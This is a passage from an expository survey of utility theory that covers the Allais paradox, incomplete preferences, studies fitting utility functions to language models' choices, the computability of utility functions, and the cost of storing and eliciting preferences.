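| Second choice, riskier | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

In each choice, the last 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so the independence axiom implies that they should not affect which option people choose. Without them, the two choices are identical. But of 72 people, 82% took the safer option in the first choice and 83% took the riskier one in the second.

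No utility function fits both majority choices. Set u(0) = 0. Preferring the safer option in the first choice requires

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

Preferring the riskier option in the second requires 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400), which contradicts it.

Noise explains this result less easily than it explains Tversky's cycles. The difference in expected utility between the safer and riskier options is the same in both choices, 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500). If people make more mistakes when that difference is small, they should pick the safer option about equally often in both.

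In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues gave the problems from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items, though the effects were often smaller. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on the Allais pattern in 2022 and called it fragile. It appeared mostly with large hypothetical prizes and when the middle prize was close to the top one, and some designs reversed it.

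People may show the Allais pattern because they dislike complicated gambles. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, derive a representation that subtracts a complexity penalty from expected utility. In one version, the penalty depends only on how many different prizes a lottery can give. In the first choice above, the safer option has one possible prize and the riskier one has three, while in the second choice both have two. A large enough penalty for the third prize therefore produces the Allais pattern, even in someone who otherwise maximises expected utility.

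### Completeness: telling "I don't know" from "equally good"

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied choices between a bet with a known chance of winning and a bet with an unknown one. Participants could also let a random device decide. Someone with complete preferences might do so when the known chance makes the two bets equally good to her, say at 40%. She should then choose the known bet at any higher chance and the unknown bet at any lower one. If she lets the device decide at both 35% and 45%, this suggests, by the small-improvement argument, that she cannot rank the bets.

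About half the participants chose in a way that fits incomplete preferences. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* argues that choice mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern. Hedging is harder to rule out. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the random device because it halves her exposure to them. Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to distinguish between such explanations. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) finds evidence that people randomise for each of three reasons, which are indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

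In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people directly about their preferences instead of using randomisation. The 639 participants compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used these rankings to predict which of two other gambles each participant would prefer, and the prediction could determine the participant's bonus. The algorithm ignored questions answered with "I don't know", so participants had a reason not to guess.

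"I don't know" came up in only about 3% of comparisons, but 39% of participants used it at least once. Several checks suggest that they did not simply mean indifference:

- When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them equal and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.
- When the experimenters hid one payment in each gamble, 36% of a separate group said they didn't know if the hidden payments could differ, but only 3% did if the payments were the same.
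- People said "I don't know" about gambles with very different payments, and "exactly the same" about more similar ones.

The difficulty seems to come more from people's tastes than from their beliefs about the world. Even when the experimenters stated the probabilities, 37% of participants said "I don't know" at least once. A set of utility functions that must agree, like the taxi designer's, fits this result better than a set of probabilities does.

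Participants also faced every comparison without the option to call it a tie or say they could not rank the pair. Violations of transitivity were far more common in these forced choices, and about a third of them involved questions that people had called ties or could not rank. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when all four answers were available. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incompleteness that people may not notice in themselves, and find it in 95% of participants. Random slips could also produce a figure that high, because anyone who slips 14% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in more than forty questions. The reversals did cluster on questions that other people said they could not answer, but random slips would also be more common on hard questions.

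Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reached a similar result by a different method, letting 138 participants pick several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, usually one that gave some items equal utility.

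### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and required them to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

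They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))).

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give. However, many of the 500 outcomes differ enormously in importance, so a model could avoid cycles among a parrot, a cured child and a war without having very consistent values.

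Mazeika's team also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, as expected if those models come closer to satisfying the independence axiom.

Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how decisively models chose, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines its completeness index as the probability that a model picks one of the options on the menu. Neither measure shows whether a model can rank the options, the question Nielsen and Rigotti tried to answer for people.

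Newer models give similar results on the original kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four subject areas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. But when the paper tested the models' behaviour, these preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real tasks instead of descriptions, and again found that more capable models were more consistent. It also cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency in such choices.

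### Order, wording and the option of not choosing

Some models answer "A" whichever option is listed first. When the prompt doesn't allow indifference as an answer, Mazeika and colleagues treat this pattern as indifference, since averaging over both orders gives a 50% preference. Averaging made the utilities fit better, but it can also hide inconsistency, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?*.

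The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, at six levels of severity. They recorded each model's probability of answering "1" or "2" for all 21 pairs of principles, at each severity level and in each order of presentation.

| Test | Sets of choices that passed, out of 60 |
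|---|---|
| One ranking predicts every majority choice | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every choice with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives the exact probabilities | 13 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets in the second row. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all severities and orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, which differed from every ranking in that model's separate sets.

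The first row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, a single ranking would fit only about one set in 400. A set also fails if just one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, so if 1% of triples formed cycles, up to 35% of sets could fail. The effect of order is a more serious problem. A model that always chose the first violation would pass the transitivity test if the experimenter always listed the principles in the same sequence, but its ranking would be no evidence of its values. Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning to read these probabilities, so their results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

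Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of majority cycles: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at a rate at least as high as either of those. All the models violated it by more than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

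This rules out Bradley–Terry scores and any other single set of scores with the same random error for every option, but not the model that Mazeika's team used, which lets the variance differ between options. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and variances of 49, 1 and 1. Then B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 66% of the time because A's utility varies so much.

Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that a model switches between several consistent rankings, perhaps because its training data came from people with different values. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking. But competing values cannot be the whole explanation, because describing some models' comparisons of US city populations also took several rankings. For OLMo 3 7B, the mixture contained the equivalent of about two rankings for the moral dilemmas and nearly five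 for the cities.

A model's expressed preferences also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. Mazeika's team found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered that option.

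The neutral answers undermine the exchange rate of ten to one. If GPT-4o is indifferent between two options and some slight tendency consistently breaks the tie the same way, its choices will look like a preference, and the fitted utilities cannot distinguish the two cases. The forced answers could still be meaningful, since GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while still leaning one way when it has to choose, as a person might.

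Wording seems to affect models' rankings of very different outcomes less than their opinions on a single question. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the list of answers. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

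### Ideals and behaviour

Defenders of the axioms can accept all these violations and reply that the axioms describe how an agent should choose. They can compare the violations to people's mistakes in arithmetic, which are no reason to revise arithmetic. There is some evidence that people see their own choices this way. Dong and Mononen cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of participants wanted their choices to follow a rule close to independence, under which replacing a part that two lotteries share leaves their ranking unchanged.

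This reply works well for a designer who writes down a goal and can check it for consistency. It helps less when the designer infers a goal from people's choices, as in reward modeling, because choices that violate the axioms are then errors in the data. The axioms also do not determine how to correct those errors. Someone who made both Allais choices and regrets the inconsistency could switch to the riskier option in the first or to the safer option in the second. Either change satisfies independence, but they imply different utilities for 2,400.

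## Computability proofs: preferences that obey the axioms but no algorithm can evaluate

An agent's preferences might satisfy all the vNM axioms even if no algorithm can compute its utilities, because any utility function on outcomes, computable or not, gives preferences that satisfy the axioms.

Suppose a person cares only about the probability of a good outcome, and the outcomes are the whole numbers. Every algorithm is a finite text, so there is a list of all the algorithms that sort the whole numbers into good and bad. If she considers n good exactly when the nth algorithm on the list classifies it as bad, no algorithm reproduces her division. There are uncountably many ways to divide the whole numbers into good and bad but only countably many algorithms, so nearly all such preferences are uncomputable.

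### Preferring programs that halt

Suppose the outcomes are computer programs that take no input. A collector assigns 1 to every program that halts and 0 to every program that runs forever, and ranks lotteries by the probability of getting a program that halts. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

No algorithm computes her utility function. If some algorithm H did, we could write a program that runs H on the program's own code, loops forever if H returns 1, and halts if H returns 0. H would then be wrong about this program whichever value it returned.

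Rescaling the utility function does not make it computable, because every expected utility function for her preferences gives all halting programs one value and all others a lower value. An algorithm that approximated these values closely enough to tell them apart would again determine which programs halt.

A small change to her preferences makes the utilities computable. Suppose she assigns utility 2⁻ᵗ to a program that halts at step t, and still assigns 0 to programs that never halt. To find a program's utility to within 2⁻ᵏ, we can run it for k steps. If it halts, we know its utility exactly. Otherwise, its utility is below 2⁻ᵏ, so 0 is close enough. She still prefers every halting program to every program that runs forever, but now she prefers programs that halt sooner.

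A utility function can be uncomputable even with only three outcomes. Suppose a patient assigns utility 1 to full recovery, 0 to death, and 0.h₁h₂h₃… to partial recovery, where the digit hₙ is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs halts and 0 otherwise. She prefers partial recovery to a 10% chance of full recovery (and death otherwise) exactly when the first program halts. Once we know h₁, we can find h₂ with a similar comparison, and so on. An algorithm that could determine her preference in every such comparison would solve the halting problem.

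In these examples, no algorithm can evaluate the preferences either. It is harder to say whether preferences that an algorithm can evaluate always have a computable utility function.

### Richter and Wong's theorem

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, prove that they do when the options are bundles of goods. A real number is computable if an algorithm can approximate it to within any chosen error, as with √2 and π. In their model, a bundle contains a non-negative computable amount of each of finitely many goods, and a code for a bundle is a whole number that identifies programs for approximating those amounts. There are only countably many programs, and therefore countably many bundles, so any complete and transitive preferences over bundles have a utility function. The theorem concerns whether one of these functions is computable.

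Richter and Wong call a preference relation computable if some algorithm, given codes for any two bundles A and B, returns 1 exactly when A ≻ B. Otherwise it may run forever. The algorithm can therefore confirm every strict preference but may be unable to confirm indifference.

Requiring an algorithm to detect every case of indifference would exclude ordinary preferences. Suppose a shopper wants as much sugar as possible and is choosing between two bags. One holds exactly 1 kilogram, and the other holds 1 + 2⁻ᵗ kilograms if a certain program halts at step t, or exactly 1 kilogram if it never halts. Both amounts are computable, but she is indifferent between the bags exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can detect for every program.

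The theorem states that a strict preference relation over these bundles is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function. The "if" direction is easy to prove. Given a computable utility function, an algorithm can approximate the utilities of A and B more and more closely until the possible values for A all lie above those for B. If the utilities are equal, the algorithm runs forever, as the definition allows.

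The other direction requires a new construction. The earlier formula for order-separable preferences depends on whether each qₙ is worse than, better than or tied with x. If q₁ is tied with x, an algorithm that can confirm only strict preferences will run forever without determining whether q₁ contributes 1/2, −1/2 or 0. Richter and Wong point out that traditional constructions such as Debreu's have the same defect, because they require an algorithm for indifference.

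Their own construction uses only strict preferences. If all bundles are equally good, any computable constant works as the utility function. Otherwise, an algorithm lists bundles v₁, v₂, v₃, … with rational amounts. No two of them are tied, none is best or worst among all bundles, and whenever A ≻ B, some vₖ lies strictly between A and B. To build the list, the algorithm runs many comparisons in parallel and uses each result as it arrives. It then matches the listed bundles with the rational numbers between 0 and 1, so that a better bundle vₖ gets a higher number rₖ. The utility of any bundle x is the greatest lower bound of the numbers rₖ for which vₖ ≻ x, or 1 if no bundle is better than x.

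To compute this utility, the algorithm compares x with all the listed bundles in parallel. Confirming that vₖ ≻ x shows that u(x) is at most rₖ, and confirming that x ≻ vₖ shows that it is at least rₖ. The algorithm stops when the two bounds are close enough. If x is tied with a listed bundle whose number is 0.4, that comparison never ends, but the algorithm can still bound u(x) because it will eventually confirm that x is better than a bundle with the number 0.399 and worse than one with 0.401.

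The list can exist only if there is a bundle strictly between A and B whenever A ≻ B. Suppose there were none. Every bundle would then be either better than B or worse than A, but not both, and the algorithm could find out which. Test the midpoint of the line segment from A to B, and replace A with it if it is better than B, or B with it if it is worse than A. Repeating this halves the segment each time, and its endpoints converge to a computable bundle Z. Suppose Z is better than B. Computable preferences are topologically continuous, so all bundles close enough to Z are also better than B. These include endpoints on B's side of the segment, which are worse than A, contradicting the assumption that no bundle is both. The same argument works if Z is worse than A.

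Richter and Wong don't have to assume topological continuity, because it follows from computability. Roughly, an algorithm confirms a preference after reading only finitely many digits of each amount, so it would give the same answer for any bundles that share those digits.

A computable utility function does not guarantee a computable best choice. In 1958, Georg Kreisel described computable functions that reach their maximum only at uncomputable points. Richter and Wong prove that this cannot happen on a shopper's budget if her utility function is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. If every budget also has a single best bundle, one algorithm can compute it from the prices and her income.

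### Why a counterexample to Debreu's theorem does not conflict

Five years earlier, Bridges and Richman (1991), in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion ("recursive" is an older word for computable). The two results are compatible because Debreu's theorem is much broader. It applies to every second countable space of options, whereas Richter and Wong's covers only bundles of goods, and only when an algorithm can confirm every strict preference. Their theorem rules out exceptions under those conditions, so a counterexample to a computable version of Debreu's theorem must use other options or a weaker kind of access to preferences.

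An example shows how much the kind of access matters. Suppose each program in a list of all programs has a red ticket and a blue ticket. The red ticket is better if the program never halts, and the two are equally good if it halts. Tickets for later programs beat tickets for earlier ones. If we treat each ticket as an isolated point, these preferences satisfy all of Debreu's assumptions. An algorithm can confirm every weak preference that holds. A program's red ticket is always at least as good as its blue one, and when the two are equally good, the algorithm can confirm this by running the program until it halts.

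But these preferences have no computable utility function. By the easy direction of the argument above, such a function would let an algorithm confirm that the red ticket is strictly better whenever the program never halts. If the program does halt, running it at the same time would confirm that. Together, the two procedures would solve the halting problem.

The set of options matters because Richter and Wong's proof repeatedly takes midpoints. The proof doesn't work for the whole numbers, for example, because there is no whole number between 3 and 4, even though "more is better" has a computable utility function there. Bridges (1994), in *The Constructive Theory of Preference Relations on a Locally Compact Space .2*, proves another positive result, that certain preferences have continuous utility functions. This result also concerns convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between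 any two of their members. Bridges works in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must provide a method for finding it.

Constructive mathematicians also object to splitting a proof into cases without a way to tell which case applies. Richter and Wong do this without comment when they treat the case in which all bundles are equally good separately, and the usual proof of the vNM theorem does the same for lotteries. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) shows that this can matter when preferences depend on what is known so far. Suppose the first of two prizes is better if an open mathematical conjecture is true, and the second is better if it is false. Until somebody settles the conjecture, no two different lotteries over the prizes can be ranked, even as equally good.

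At this stage there are no strict preferences, so nothing violates Prasad's versions of the axioms. Yet there is no utility function, because each prize's utility in his model must be the same number now and in both possible futures, while the first prize must have the higher number in one future and the lower number in the other. He restores the theorem by adding an axiom requiring that one can establish either that some lottery is better than another or that all lotteries are equally good.

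This failure depends on how the model represents knowledge, because its utilities cannot become more precise as a search continues. An algorithm that looks for a proof could assign 0 to the second prize and give the first a utility of 2⁻ᵗ if it finds a proof at step t, −2⁻ᵗ if it finds a disproof at step t, and 0 if it never finds either. These utilities are computable in the same way as those of the collector who prefers programs that halt sooner.

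### A computable version of the vNM theorem

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (*Synthese*, 2025), Lopez-Wild asks when preferences over lotteries have a computable utility function. He wants to know when we can represent an agent as maximising a utility that it could compute. He also has in mind an economist who observes a person's preferences and wants to predict that person's later choices. The economist needs the utility function itself, not just the knowledge that one exists.

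The outcomes form a computable Polish space. This is a complete metric space with a list of simple points that come arbitrarily close to every outcome and an algorithm for computing the distance between any two simple points. Amounts of money are an example, with the rational amounts as simple points. The lotteries are all the probability distributions over outcomes, including continuous ones such as the normal distribution. A simple lottery assigns rational probabilities to finitely many simple points. Two lotteries are close if moving nearly all the probability a short distance turns one into the other.

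Lopez-Wild keeps the vNM axioms and adds two conditions. Preferences over lotteries must be topologically continuous, and there must be a single algorithm that, given any simple lottery D, lists balls whose union is the set of all lotteries better than D. The algorithm must do the same for the lotteries worse than D. Each ball has a simple lottery at its centre and a rational radius. As in Richter and Wong's definition, the algorithm can therefore confirm strict preferences but may never confirm a tie.

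He proves that there is then a computable utility function on outcomes whose expected value represents the preferences. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation with computable coefficients.

The usual proof of the vNM theorem uses the probability at which a lottery between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as x. It shows that this probability exists but not how to find it, and an algorithm may be unable to confirm the indifference that identifies it. Lopez-Wild uses strict preferences to bound the utility from above and below. Suppose R and S are simple lotteries with utilities 0 and 1. To confirm that another simple lottery D has a utility above 0.3, the algorithm checks whether D is better than a 30% chance of S and a 70% chance of R. To confirm that D has a utility above 2, it checks whether an even chance of D or R is better than S. Tests like these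 give upper and lower bounds on the utility of every simple lottery, and simple lotteries then bound the utility of any other lottery.

The conditions require the utility function to be bounded, which excludes some familiar ones. For example, someone who values money at its dollar amount violates topological continuity. With this notion of closeness, a 1/n chance of n² dollars approaches a guaranteed payout of zero as n grows, although its average payout is n dollars.

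Lopez-Wild proves the converse when the outcomes are computably compact, which means that an algorithm can reduce any suitable list of open sets covering the space to a finite part that still covers it. He leaves open whether this assumption is necessary. But his proof uses it only to get a computable bound on the utility function, and every bounded function is bounded by some whole number. The converse therefore seems to hold for all bounded computable utility functions. It cannot hold for unbounded ones, because the lotteries include gambles like the St Petersburg gamble.

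Lopez-Wild chooses computability over complexity (how much time and memory a problem takes) as a middle ground between ideal and realistic agents. Humans, animals and current machine learning systems can presumably compute only what a Turing machine can, so the restriction is realistic but still very permissive. It also ignores any particular agent's speed and memory, which makes general conclusions easier to draw, and mathematicians understand computability much better than complexity. He concedes that a working economist needs an efficient algorithm. His theorem gives conditions under which it makes sense to look for one, but a utility function that satisfies them could still take far too long to evaluate.

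### The procrastination button

Lopez-Wild's theorem assigns a number to each outcome, and an outcome may be a complete possible world. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent need not have a computable utility function over worlds. In one of his examples, an agent could press a button on any day of an endless future. A world has utility 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise.

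No algorithm can compute this utility from a day-by-day record of the world. If the agent never presses the button, an algorithm would have to return a number close to 0 after reading finitely many days, say the first thousand. It would return the same number if the first press came on day 1,001, although the utility would then be 1.

Ranking lotteries over worlds by the probability that the agent ever presses the button satisfies the vNM axioms but violates Lopez-Wild's condition of topological continuity. A world whose only press comes on day n matches the world without a press until day n. However large n is, the first world has utility 1 and the second has utility 0.

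The agent may still be able to compute everything it needs for its decisions. Demski draws on Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory, which assigns values to propositions instead of worlds. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never press the button and a 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ chance that the first press will come on day n. The proposition that there is no press in the first n days then has the value 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is the probability of a later press given none so far. This is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one day without a press and 1/5 after two.

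These values are coherent from one day to the next. After one day without a press, the chance of a press on the second day is 1/6, so the value should be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3. The agent can compute all these values without evaluating a complete world.

If the agent is instead certain that it will press the button exactly when some program halts, it can predict each day by running the program for one more step, but there may be no general method for determining whether it will ever press the button. The agent would have to estimate the answer and revise the estimate as it learned more. Demski's approach therefore removes the need to compute the utility of a world, but not the difficulty of forming good expectations.

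One reply is that such preferences should be excluded. The example takes its name from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent reasons that waiting another day won't reduce its reward as long as it presses the button later. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button and gets the worst outcome. It also could not tell from any finite amount of experience that it had failed. If a first press on day n were worth 2⁻ⁿ instead of 1, the utility function would be continuous and computable, and each day's delay would halve the reward.

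But this changes the goal. Someone who puts a message in a bottle may want somebody to find it one day and not care when. The vNM axioms give no reason to call her irrational, so anyone who excludes her preferences needs a further axiom and an argument for it. The procrastination paradox is not a strong argument for such an axiom, because the fault lies in the agent's planning rather than its preferences. Pressing the button today is an optimal plan under those preferences.

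## The cost of finding and storing a utility function

Even if an algorithm can compute a utility function, storing it may take more memory than anyone has, and finding it may require asking a person more questions than they could answer. Suppose a customer looking for a flat cares about 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a balcony or a garden. There are 2²⁰ possible flats, a little over a million, and every complete and transitive ranking of them has a utility function. But for most rankings, no description of that function is much shorter than a list of all the flats in order.

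### The counting bound

With n yes-or-no attributes, there are N = 2ⁿ outcomes and N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank them without ties. Since b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ rankings, a typical ranking needs about log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N(log₂ N − 1.44). A cleverer code would hardly help, because in any code fewer than one ranking in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than log₂(N!).

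An additive utility function gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weights of the attributes a flat has. For n attributes, it consists of only n numbers.

| Attributes | Outcomes | Bits for a typical ranking | Bits that suffice for an additive ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,800 | 159 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 19.5 million | 634 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3,963 |

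The last column comes from counting the additive rankings. Comparing two flats means checking which of two sums of weights is larger, so each comparison divides the n-dimensional space of possible weights along a plane. There are fewer than 3ⁿ such planes, because each attribute favours the first flat, favours the second or is the same in both. These planes cut the space into fewer than 3^(n²) regions. All the weights in a region give the same ranking, so about 1.6n² bits are enough to identify a ranking.

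The bound also applies to reward models. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, enough to store a typical ranking of about 3.7 billion responses. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word responses. A reward model can therefore work well only if people's preferences over text have patterns that allow a much shorter description.

### Compact descriptions and what they give up

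Additive utilities cannot represent preferences in which attributes interact. Suppose the customer prefers a garden to a parking space if the flat has no balcony, but prefers the parking space if it has a balcony. An additive utility would have to assign the garden both a larger and a smaller weight than the parking space.

Generalized additive utilities avoid this by using one table for each group of attributes and adding the values from the tables. The customer's table for balcony and garden could hold 0 for neither, 5 for either and 6 for both, with 3 points for parking in a separate table. The garden is worth 5 points without a balcony and 1 point with one. The groups may overlap. If 20 attributes form a chain in which each shares a table with the next, there are 19 tables of four entries, or 76 numbers. A single group of all 20 attributes can represent any utility function, but its table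 has about a million entries.

Overlapping groups make the numbers harder to interpret. If the garden appears in two tables, moving two of its points from one table to the other leaves every total unchanged, so the customer cannot say what the garden is worth in either table. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) therefore redefines the entries so that each has its own meaning and customers can be asked about it. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012), additive models remained by far the most common in practice.

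Logical formulas can describe some interactions among many attributes more briefly than tables. Each formula is assigned a number, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true in it. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) gives the example u(p ∧ q) = −10, which penalises any plan that ends with both p and q true. The customer could give 10 points to any flat with at least one of the 20 attributes, using a formula of about 40 symbols. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) points out that with all-or-nothing goals, the length of the utility function's description depends on the number of goals, not on how detailed the description of the world is. This language can represent every ranking if it uses one formula per outcome, but then it saves no space.

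With all three kinds of description, comparing two flats is easy, because one can calculate both totals. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, use no numbers, and comparisons can be much harder. Suppose the customer makes these statements, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

- She prefers a flat near a station to one far from it.
- Near a station, she prefers not to have a parking space.
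- Far from a station, she prefers to have one.
- She prefers having a garden to having none.

A CP-net records such statements as a graph with a table for each attribute. Here an arrow runs from the station to the parking space because her preference about parking depends on the station. An attribute that depends on k others may need a table with 2ᵏ rows.

A CP-net ranks one flat above another if a series of single changes, each an improvement, leads from the second to the first. For example, a flat near the station without parking ranks above a flat far from the station with parking, because moving the second flat near the station improves it and then removing the parking space improves it again. But no such series connects a flat near the station without a garden to a flat far from the station with a garden. The CP-net leaves these two unranked because it contains no information about how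 much a garden is worth compared with being near the station.

Finding a series of improvements can take a very long time because the series may have to change the same attribute repeatedly. *CP-nets* (2011) shows that deciding whether one outcome beats another is NP-hard in general, though polynomial-time algorithms exist for yes-or-no attributes if the graph is a tree or a similar structure called a polytree. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that if the graph may contain cycles, both this problem and checking whether the statements are consistent are PSPACE-complete. They are then among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof draws on automated planning, treating each change to an outcome as an action in a plan.

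If the graph has no cycles, finding one complete ranking that fits the statements is still easy. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) gives a time of order nm² for ranking m outcomes with n attributes this way. The hard problem is deciding whether every ranking that fits the statements puts A above B.

CP-nets are also less compact than more general languages of conditional preference statements. Suppose the customer wants a long lease if a flat has all 20 attributes and a short lease if any is missing. Twenty-one statements express this, one for the complete flat and one for each missing attribute. But a CP-net needs a table for the lease with a row for each of the roughly one million combinations of attributes. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021) uses an example of this form to show how much compactness is lost by restricting a language to CP-nets.

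### Quick comparisons and costly numbers

The time and memory needed to find and store a utility function also depend on which numbers represent the ranking. For example, consider a ranking built from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. Its outcomes are the 2ⁿ ways to assign truth values to the variables, plus a marker m. Assignments that satisfy the formula rank below m, and all others rank above it. Within each group, assignments are read as binary numbers, and larger numbers rank higher.

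Comparisons are quick because they only require checking whether each assignment satisfies the formula. One utility function is also quick to compute. If b is the assignment read as a binary number, a satisfying assignment gets utility b − 2ⁿ, the marker gets 0 and any other assignment gets b + 1. The table shows the result for the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)", with the truth values of x, y and z written as three digits.

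| Outcome, from worst to best | Cheap utility | Number of outcomes it beats |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | −6 | 0 |
| 011 | −5 | 1 |
| 101 | −3 | 2 |
| 111 | −1 | 3 |
| m | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 1 | 5 |
| 001 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 |
| 110 | 7 | 8 |

The last column is the counting utility from the existence proof for finite sets. Its value at m is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. No known algorithm can compute that number in polynomial time for every formula, and computing it would settle whether any satisfying assignment exists, which is an NP-hard problem. Both columns represent the same preferences, but the last may require counting solutions among 2ⁿ candidates, while the other requires only a single check of the formula.

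Hemaspaandra, Kosub and colleagues (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing the Size of an Interval*, prove a general version. For any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, there is a total order in which any two items can be compared quickly. Each instance of the problem has an easily computed pair of markers in that order, and the number of items between them equals the number of solutions.

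It can even be hard to tell whether two items in such an order are next to each other. If we add a second marker below everything else in the example, the two markers are neighbours exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that neighbours are quick to recognise in every order of this kind only if P = NP. They also construct an order in which neighbours are quick to recognise but counting is still hard. It uses formulas without "not", which can be satisfied by making every variable true, but counting all their solutions is as hard as for formulas in general.

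Expected utility leaves less freedom to choose numbers that are easy to compute, because only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Suppose someone is indifferent between m and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise, where p is the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the utility of m must be p, which is hard to compute. Her preferences between m and lotteries of this kind are also hard to compute.

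### How many questions it takes

With a scalar score, ranking K options takes K evaluations and an ordinary sort of the numbers. Without a score, comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 questions. A sorting algorithm needs only about K log₂ K, because if someone prefers A to B and B to C, it can skip comparing A and C. Ranking 1,000 responses from a language model therefore takes 1,000 evaluations with a score, about 10,000 comparisons with a sorting algorithm and no score, or 499,500 comparisons if every pair is compared.

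Sorting takes fewer questions than comparing every pair because it assumes that preferences are transitive. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the algorithm can place A above C without asking about that pair. If the person in fact prefers C to A, the algorithm may not detect the cycle and will still return a ranking. A developer who wants to know whether preferences are cyclic therefore has to ask some questions that a sorting algorithm would skip.

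Sorting cannot take far fewer than K log₂ K questions in the worst case. Each answer provides at most one bit, so finding an arbitrary ranking takes at least log₂(K!) answers in the worst case, the same number as in the storage bound. If the customer's ranking of the million flats had no structure, she would have to answer about 19.5 million questions, which would take about three years at one every five seconds without a break.

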